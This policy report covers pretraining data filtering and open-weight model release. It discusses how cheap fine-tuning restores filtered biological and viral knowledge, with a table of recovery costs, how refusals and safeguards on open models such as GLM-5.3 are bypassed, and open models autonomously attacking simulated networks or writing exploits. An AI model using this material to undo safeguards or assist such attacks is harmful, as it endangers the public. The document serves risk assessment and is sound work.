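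Filtering had a different weakness, which appeared when the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract along with each question. The filtered models could use the abstract as well as the unfiltered one could. Combining filtering with circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. A model with a search tool could find such passages for itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for the information could also read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a novice would need the most help combining dozens of papers into a workable plan. The experiment leaves open whether a filtered model could do this, because the researchers wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, and so tested little more than reading.

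The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, expecting it to make true information harder to learn. The false information gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological terms, which helped them guess.

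These were small models without instruction training, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original WMDP biology test. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep specialised facts out of a modest model. It gives no direct evidence about a model that reasons well enough to work out some of the missing facts.

### Filtering in protein models

Many specialised biological models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. They are much smaller than leading language models, and developers typically release their weights. The usual safeguard has been to filter the training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on viral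 sequences partly restored the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much ability the filter had removed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team led by AISI, solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. They used the design of ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein, much as a language model predicts missing words. They trained it at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

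Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. It significantly reduced the ability to rank the effects of mutations in these proteins only in the two largest models. In models with at least 150 million parameters, internal activity also revealed less about which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed, and in some cases improved slightly.

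Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the researchers removed all viruses from the training data. On non-viral proteins, the gain was almost the same with or without the filter. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in text models. A small model learns mostly general patterns, which it can pick up from the permitted data, while a larger one also learns details that only the removed data contains.

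The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, which the average doesn't show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss in predicting amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had got worse. For the family that includes influenza, those predictions barely changed. A developer that reported only the average could give the impression that the filter is a safeguard against viruses for which it had almost no effect.

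Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. The table gives the computing cost of matching the unfiltered model, at their assumed price of $4 an hour for an H100 chip. The first column is for proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses.

| Parameters | Restoring prediction of amino acids | Restoring prediction of mutation effects |
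|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–24 |

The restored models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the recovery was more than superficial. After further training on laboratory measurements, a restored model and an unfiltered one predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins almost equally well.

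An attacker might not need viral data to recover part of the ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutation effects. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33%.

The cost of recovery rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose about three to six times while the model grew by a factor of 4.6. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, recovery in a model with 30 billion parameters would take roughly $500 to $800 in computing, which is still not much of an obstacle. This extrapolation is weak, however, because the researchers tested only a few sizes of one design and trained each model once.

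AISI describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The study shows that people can restore a predictive ability with few resources, but none of its three measures shows whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a milder intervention on gpt-oss. It removed hazardous material with an existing filter and also cut several biology data sets to about half their usual size. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests but was trained without the cut in biology data. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, which suggests that halving the data had little effect.

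Halving the number of dangerous documents is much weaker than filtering out nearly all of them, because the same fact usually appears in many places. Suppose ten documents contain a particular fact. If a developer removes each one with a probability of 50%, the chance of removing all ten is about 0.1%. A filter that catches 95% of such documents would remove all ten about 60% of the time, and one that catches 99% would do so about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the filter's misses are independent, which they may not be, since a filter that misses one document in an unusual language will probably miss others. A model doesn't need all ten documents to learn the fact, so halving their number may only make it learn a little more slowly.

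An experiment on a different question supports this explanation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out text on subjects such as virology and nuclear physics. In one test they labelled only half of the training data, and because the filter could remove only labelled documents, about half of the unwanted text stayed in. The resulting models predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, so removing half the material had weakened them very little on those subjects.

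Wallace and colleagues also conclude that attackers may not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology data. This is plausible for the kinds of data OpenAI halved, since the model seems to have learned most of what it could from them. It is less clear for the hazardous material that OpenAI's other filter removed, because the comparison with o4-mini concerned the halving. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. A proper control would have required a second gpt-oss trained on the full data.

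### Why durability is hard to test

A safeguard is only as durable as the cheapest attack that defeats it. Let $c(a)$ be the full cost of an attack $a$, $s(a)$ the score the model reaches after it, and $s_0$ the score of the same model without the safeguard. The durability of the safeguard is then

$$D = \min\{\,c(a) : s(a) \ge s_0\,\}$$

If testers restore the ability for $80, they show that $D$ is at most $80. If all their attacks fail, somebody else may still find a cheaper attack that works. Tests of durability, like tests of inability, can therefore refute a developer's claim but not prove it.

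*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying too heavily on these defences. In several case studies, the researchers found that defences are very difficult to evaluate, and that the results can easily make them look more durable than they are. They advise developers to limit their claims to threats they have defined precisely and tested rigorously.

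In the results above, the conclusion depends on which attack is tested. A team would have concluded that circuit breaking worked if it had tested the method only by placing passages in the prompt, and would have missed filtering's main weakness if it had tested only by fine-tuning. The details of an attack matter too. Rathi and Radford looked for the training settings that restored each model fastest, which is a harder test than using the same settings for every model. The choice of exam can also mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues manipulated their filtered models' internal activity, multiple-choice scores rose a good deal, perhaps because the models had learned to guess better, but scores on the harder version did not.

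A claim about *Deep Ignorance* that followed this advice might state only that the filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on one collection of documents, as measured by factual questions with no relevant text in the prompt. A developer could defend that claim, but it covers only a few of the things an attacker might try.

In their 2026 review of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues accept that people can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this sufficiently difficult. They also note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so, which makes it hard to tell why filtering worked in one model and failed in another. A developer may discover a faulty filter only after a long and expensive training run. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering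 if they can learn from fewer examples, and researchers do not know how often dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter has correctly classified as harmless.

### What restoring an ability costs

The resistance in *Deep Ignorance* lasts for an impressive number of training steps, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resisting for up to 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the most training it takes to recover the lost performance. Either way, this isn't much training, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, and an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage several thousand.

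They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and hazardous documents would be harder to obtain than those harmless stand-ins. Even if collecting suitable data cost only $20,000, that would be 400 times the cost of the computing. But only one person has to collect the data and share it. An attacker could also have a stronger AI model write some of the material.

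For protein models, this obstacle largely disappears because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of data out of their estimates. They suggest controlling access to the most dangerous sequences, and their results give some reason to think this would help. When they filtered out only some viruses, the models got worse mainly at those viruses, so learning about one family did not make up for missing data on another. Such controls would only work for sequences that are not yet public, and many already are.

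Skilled labour is the remaining obstacle for attackers. GovAI notes that fine-tuning a biological model has historically taken time and skill, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't completely block them. Coding agents can now do some of the fine-tuning work, so attackers may need less time and skill even if the model and the data stay the same.

An attacker can also use a different model instead of restoring the filtered one. The attacker then need spend only the lesser of two amounts: the cost of restoring the model, including computing, data and labour, or the cost of the cheapest equally useful alternative. If restoring a protein model takes $80 of computing and $5,000 of skilled work, but setting up a similar unfiltered model takes $1,000 of work, the attacker need spend only $1,000, however much the developer improves the filter. Such alternatives are common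 in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of the notable biological models that are not language models. Even if a developer withholds a model, attackers may be able to recreate it with coding agents. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited published information.

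In the inability claim set out earlier, filtering raises the budget $B$ at which a dangerous version becomes available, but it doesn't lower the score that someone with unlimited resources could reach. A developer can therefore count the filter as protection against people who lack the data, skill or money to undo it. For everyone else, the developer should use the model's score after testers have restored the missing knowledge.

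### Which dangers depend on knowledge

Filtering out biological knowledge has worked better than filtering out toxic or generally harmful text, which has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. In their view, a model can learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from many kinds of text, because these tendencies don't depend on such facts.

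By the same reasoning, filtering should work best against tasks where a model fails because it lacks specific information that is rare in its training data and hard for a user to find. It should do little against tasks that mainly require reasoning, programming or persistence, because the model learns those from data the developer wants to keep.

Filtering suits some biological tasks better than others. A developer could filter out details about a particular pathogen, but planning an experiment or working out why it failed also draws on ordinary laboratory science, and removing that would make the model much less useful to researchers. A filtered model with strong general skills could also make good use of a document the user supplied. The same may be true for chemical and nuclear weapons. Roland and colleagues isolated knowledge of nuclear physics, and they cite work by Anthropic in which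 filtering effectively removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cyberattacks depend much more on general skill. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding code, which the developer of a coding model can hardly filter out. Most of gpt-oss's failures on OpenAI's cyber tests, for example, came from its general weaknesses as an agent, not from missing facts. An attacker can also train a model on automatically graded security exercises, so the model can learn from practice without reading any of the documents a developer removed. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive work.

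Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity research papers from the training data but left in nearly all the programming code. They then measured how well the models predicted the text of such papers. This doesn't settle whether filtering works for cybersecurity, because a model could do badly on that measure and still be good at finding flaws in software.

A developer can check how much a task depends on missing knowledge by giving the filtered model the relevant documents and testing it again. If its score now matches an unfiltered model's, the filter protects only against people who can't find those documents. If the score stays low, the model may lack background knowledge that no short passage can supply, and an attacker would have to teach it through further training. The test must include the unfiltered model because if that model also fails the task, the filter may not be the reason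 the filtered model fails.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who need virology. To reduce this loss, Roland and colleagues direct most of what a model learns about each sensitive subject during training into a separate module, which the developer can later switch off or delete. A company could then offer virology to vetted users through its own service and publish weights with the virology module removed. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and better when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power could recover part of the ability. They also acknowledge that clean separation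 may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, as offensive and defensive hacking do.

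## Arguing from what is already available

An attacker who finds it too expensive to restore a filtered model's knowledge can download a different model. Developers of open models also cite the availability of other models to defend their releases. They argue that a release is acceptable because it adds little to what people can already do, even if an attacker would find the new model useful. The risk that a release adds is called its marginal risk.

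Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave the comparison with already available models more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public. For Inkling, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether release would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open models already pose.

1. A baseline exists, meaning that attackers can already get models or other tools with a certain level of dangerous ability.
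2. The new model does not materially exceed that baseline.
3. A model that only equals the baseline adds no harm.

None of these mentions a danger threshold. Let $M_{\text{new}}$ be the best score a given attacker could reach with the new model, and $M_{\text{old}}$ the best score the same attacker could reach with what is already available. An inability argument needs $M_{\text{new}} < \tau$. A marginal-risk argument needs only

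$$M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest increase the developer considers immaterial. If existing models are already above $\tau$, this argument can succeed for a model that is plainly dangerous.

### Measuring the baseline

The baseline should include only what the attacker could actually use. For its biology comparison, OpenAI tested a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as an upper limit on what someone might get from the hosted model by tricking it. Real attackers had to work around refusals and monitoring, so that version probably sets the baseline too high, which makes a new open model look less significant than it is. The comparison with other open models doesn't have this problem.

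It has a different one, which is that developers rarely put as much effort into their rivals' models as into their own. If testers fall short of the true maximum by $g_{\text{new}}$ on the new model and by $g_{\text{old}}$ on the old one, the difference they measure is

$$(M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}) + (g_{\text{old}} - g_{\text{new}})$$

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so $g_{\text{old}}$ was probably the larger shortfall. That makes gpt-oss look further ahead of the other models than it was. Because this bias weakens the case for release, it strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

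The bias reverses if a developer tests its own model less thoroughly. The invented model from earlier scored 20 as released and 45 after fine-tuning. If the best existing open model scores 41 as released and 43 after the same fine-tuning, the new model is 2 points ahead when both are fine-tuned. A developer that fine-tunes only its own model will measure a lead of 4 points, and one that tests both as released will conclude that its model is 21 points behind.

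### What open models could do by July 2026

The baseline for cyberattacks rose quickly in 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

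ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The US models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

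The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

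The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. Ten attempts are also too few to measure reliability well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even so, a single success refutes a claim that the model can't do the task. Kimi K3 was well below the frontier and still completed an attack that a developer might have chosen as its test of inability.

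### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the date on which a closed model first matched an open model's score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) did this for hacking, and CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 most resembled. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's index of cyber ability to GLM-5.3. For general ability, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index that combines many tests.

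| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |

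Some of the spread comes from the method. Raschka's figure was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open model appeared. His figures, like the others, count from the closed model's public release, though its developer may have had the ability for some time before then.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the shorter lag of July had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Kimi's open weights came out.

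The lag is the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without a provider monitoring its use. They may have less time than the table suggests. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

### When open models already have the ability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and limited access to selected defenders. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reported that an open model had a similar ability. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the open model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

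Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models. But anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so the result matters less than it seems to.

After GLM-5.3, the developer of an equally strong open model can no longer argue that its model cannot build such attacks. It may still be able to argue inability in biology or for more demanding cyberattacks. Otherwise it has to argue that its model adds little marginal risk, which is easier now that the baseline is so high. A single dangerous release can therefore make every later release of the same strength seem to add little risk, which lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest.

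A developer can deliberately try to keep a model below the baseline. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. AISI still found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Removing the data may have weakened the model, but outsiders would need to compare it with a version trained on the full data to tell.

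### What counts as material

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines says how large an increase would be material, and an average across tests can hide an important increase on one of them. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was significantly better than other open models even before the extra fine-tuning. Troubleshooting was also the skill that OpenAI's inability argument in biology depended on, so a modest gain there could matter more than a large gain on questions that several models already answer well.

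Small tests can miss real differences too. The 13-point margin of error on TroubleshootingBench grows to about 18 points for the difference between two models' scores, if the errors are independent. Giving both models the same questions reduces this margin. Two models could get identical scores even though one is really 15 points better. So a developer should show that the top of the confidence interval for the difference is below $\delta$, not just report that it found no significant difference.

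### How small steps add up

A marginal-risk argument can be sound for every release in a series and still fail for the series as a whole. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a succession of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels without any clear jump.

Suppose the best open model scores 20 on a test where 50 is the danger threshold, and developers treat any increase of less than 5 points as immaterial. Ten more open models are then released, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added only 3 points to what was already available, but together the ten releases raise the best available score from 20 to the threshold of 50.

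Better testing wouldn't solve this problem, because the point of comparison changes with every release. A 100-task test can't reliably detect such small steps, but the problem would remain even if testers could measure each one exactly.

A developer could instead compare its model with a fixed baseline. If every release had to score within 5 points of the original 20, the second would already fail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does something like this when it measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021. But once somebody has released a model that scores 50, a fixed baseline still stops everyone else from releasing one that scores 30, which protects hardly anyone.

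A fixed ceiling set some distance below the danger threshold avoids most of that problem. With a ceiling of 40, six of the ten releases could go ahead, but the seventh, at 41, could not. The ceiling works only if every developer capable of crossing it accepts it. The baseline can also rise without a new release, because people find better ways to use the weights they already have.

### Why an equal model can still add harm

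Two models with the same score can differ in how many people can use them and at what price. Thinking Machines accepts this, calling a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability or ability to handle images and sound would make a harmful ability easier to use, but it does not say how it weighed these factors.

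Cost is the easiest of these to measure. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. For $1,000, someone could complete 80 such tasks with Claude or about 3,570 with DeepSeek. The two models would score the same on a test that records only whether a model succeeds, but the cheaper one is much more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets.

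Even serious attacks can have a low absolute cost. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 compromised six recent releases of the Firefox browser by working backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model could carry out such an attack with about $1,000 of computing.

Customisation matters because two models that score the same today may respond differently to further training. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores didn't capture how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up. A new model that only matches an existing one can also directly raise the best score an attacker can reach, if the two fail on different tasks. If each solves 30 tasks out of 100 and their failures are independent, an attacker who has both can solve about 51. Real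 models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so the gain would usually be smaller.

These effects are probably very small when several similar models are already cheap and easy to run. The premise is weakest for a model that is much smaller, cheaper or easier to adapt than others with the same score. A developer can check for this by reporting the cost of each success alongside the success rate.

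### Whether to withhold weights above a fixed level

The case for open weights rests on benefits as well as marginal risk. AISI lists some that a hosted model can't fully match. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a specific task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also needs the weights. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava on a phone without a signal.

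Defenders benefit as well. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Restricted access can provide part of this benefit. Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a company has to select those partners, and small organisations that aren't selected have to wait. The Firefox result also shows that finding a flaw first doesn't protect users if the fix reaches them too slowly.

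Opponents of restriction argue that it would not achieve its aim. Riegler and colleagues found that a small model could do well at finding flaws when it worked inside a carefully built pipeline, so withholding one large model may not remove the ability. National limits would also leave foreign models available. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in December 2026, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had prevented Ergo's release, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi.

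The predicted harm may also be slow to appear. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a month is a short time and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider.

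The argument for a fixed limit is that nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake is permanent. A fixed limit also stops risk from building up over a series of releases, each judged only by how much it adds to what is already available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with such models.

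Withholding a model's weights helps mainly when the model would be ahead of other open models. If it would be three months ahead, withholding it gives defenders up to three extra months. If it would only match the others, withholding it achieves almost nothing unless it is cheaper or easier to use than they are. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable argument for a developer that is catching up, but a poor one for a developer about to set a new baseline, even if the advance is small.

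The value of those months also differs by field. Software companies can use three months to find and patch flaws, especially with access to a strong closed model. Three months would do much less to prepare hospitals or vaccine makers for a new biological threat. A fixed limit is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, both for this reason and because leading open models already have much of the cyber ability it would be meant to contain.

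### What US policy says

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, recommended against immediate restrictions on open-weight models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to monitor the models' capabilities and prepare to act if the risks grew.

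The open models of 2026 are far more capable, but by September the federal government had still not restricted them. Mozilla wrote that month that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Some closed developers also opposed a general ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported Anthropic's opposition in July, two months before the company warned about GLM-5.3. A developer can consistently oppose a ban on all open models and want limits on the most dangerous ones.

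In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The White House showed companies its testing framework on 4 August. Participation is voluntary, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework left out American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, though an exempt model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

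Once an open model has been released, a review comes too late to change that decision. The White House may have recognised this, because by 13 August it was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). A week later, Stan reported that open-weight AI was missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security (*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026).

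CAISI's own work shows how much the timing matters. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights became public, when its findings could only inform defenders. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service first, so CAISI was able to publish its results four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot could still have changed its plans in that time, although neither government had the power to make it do so.
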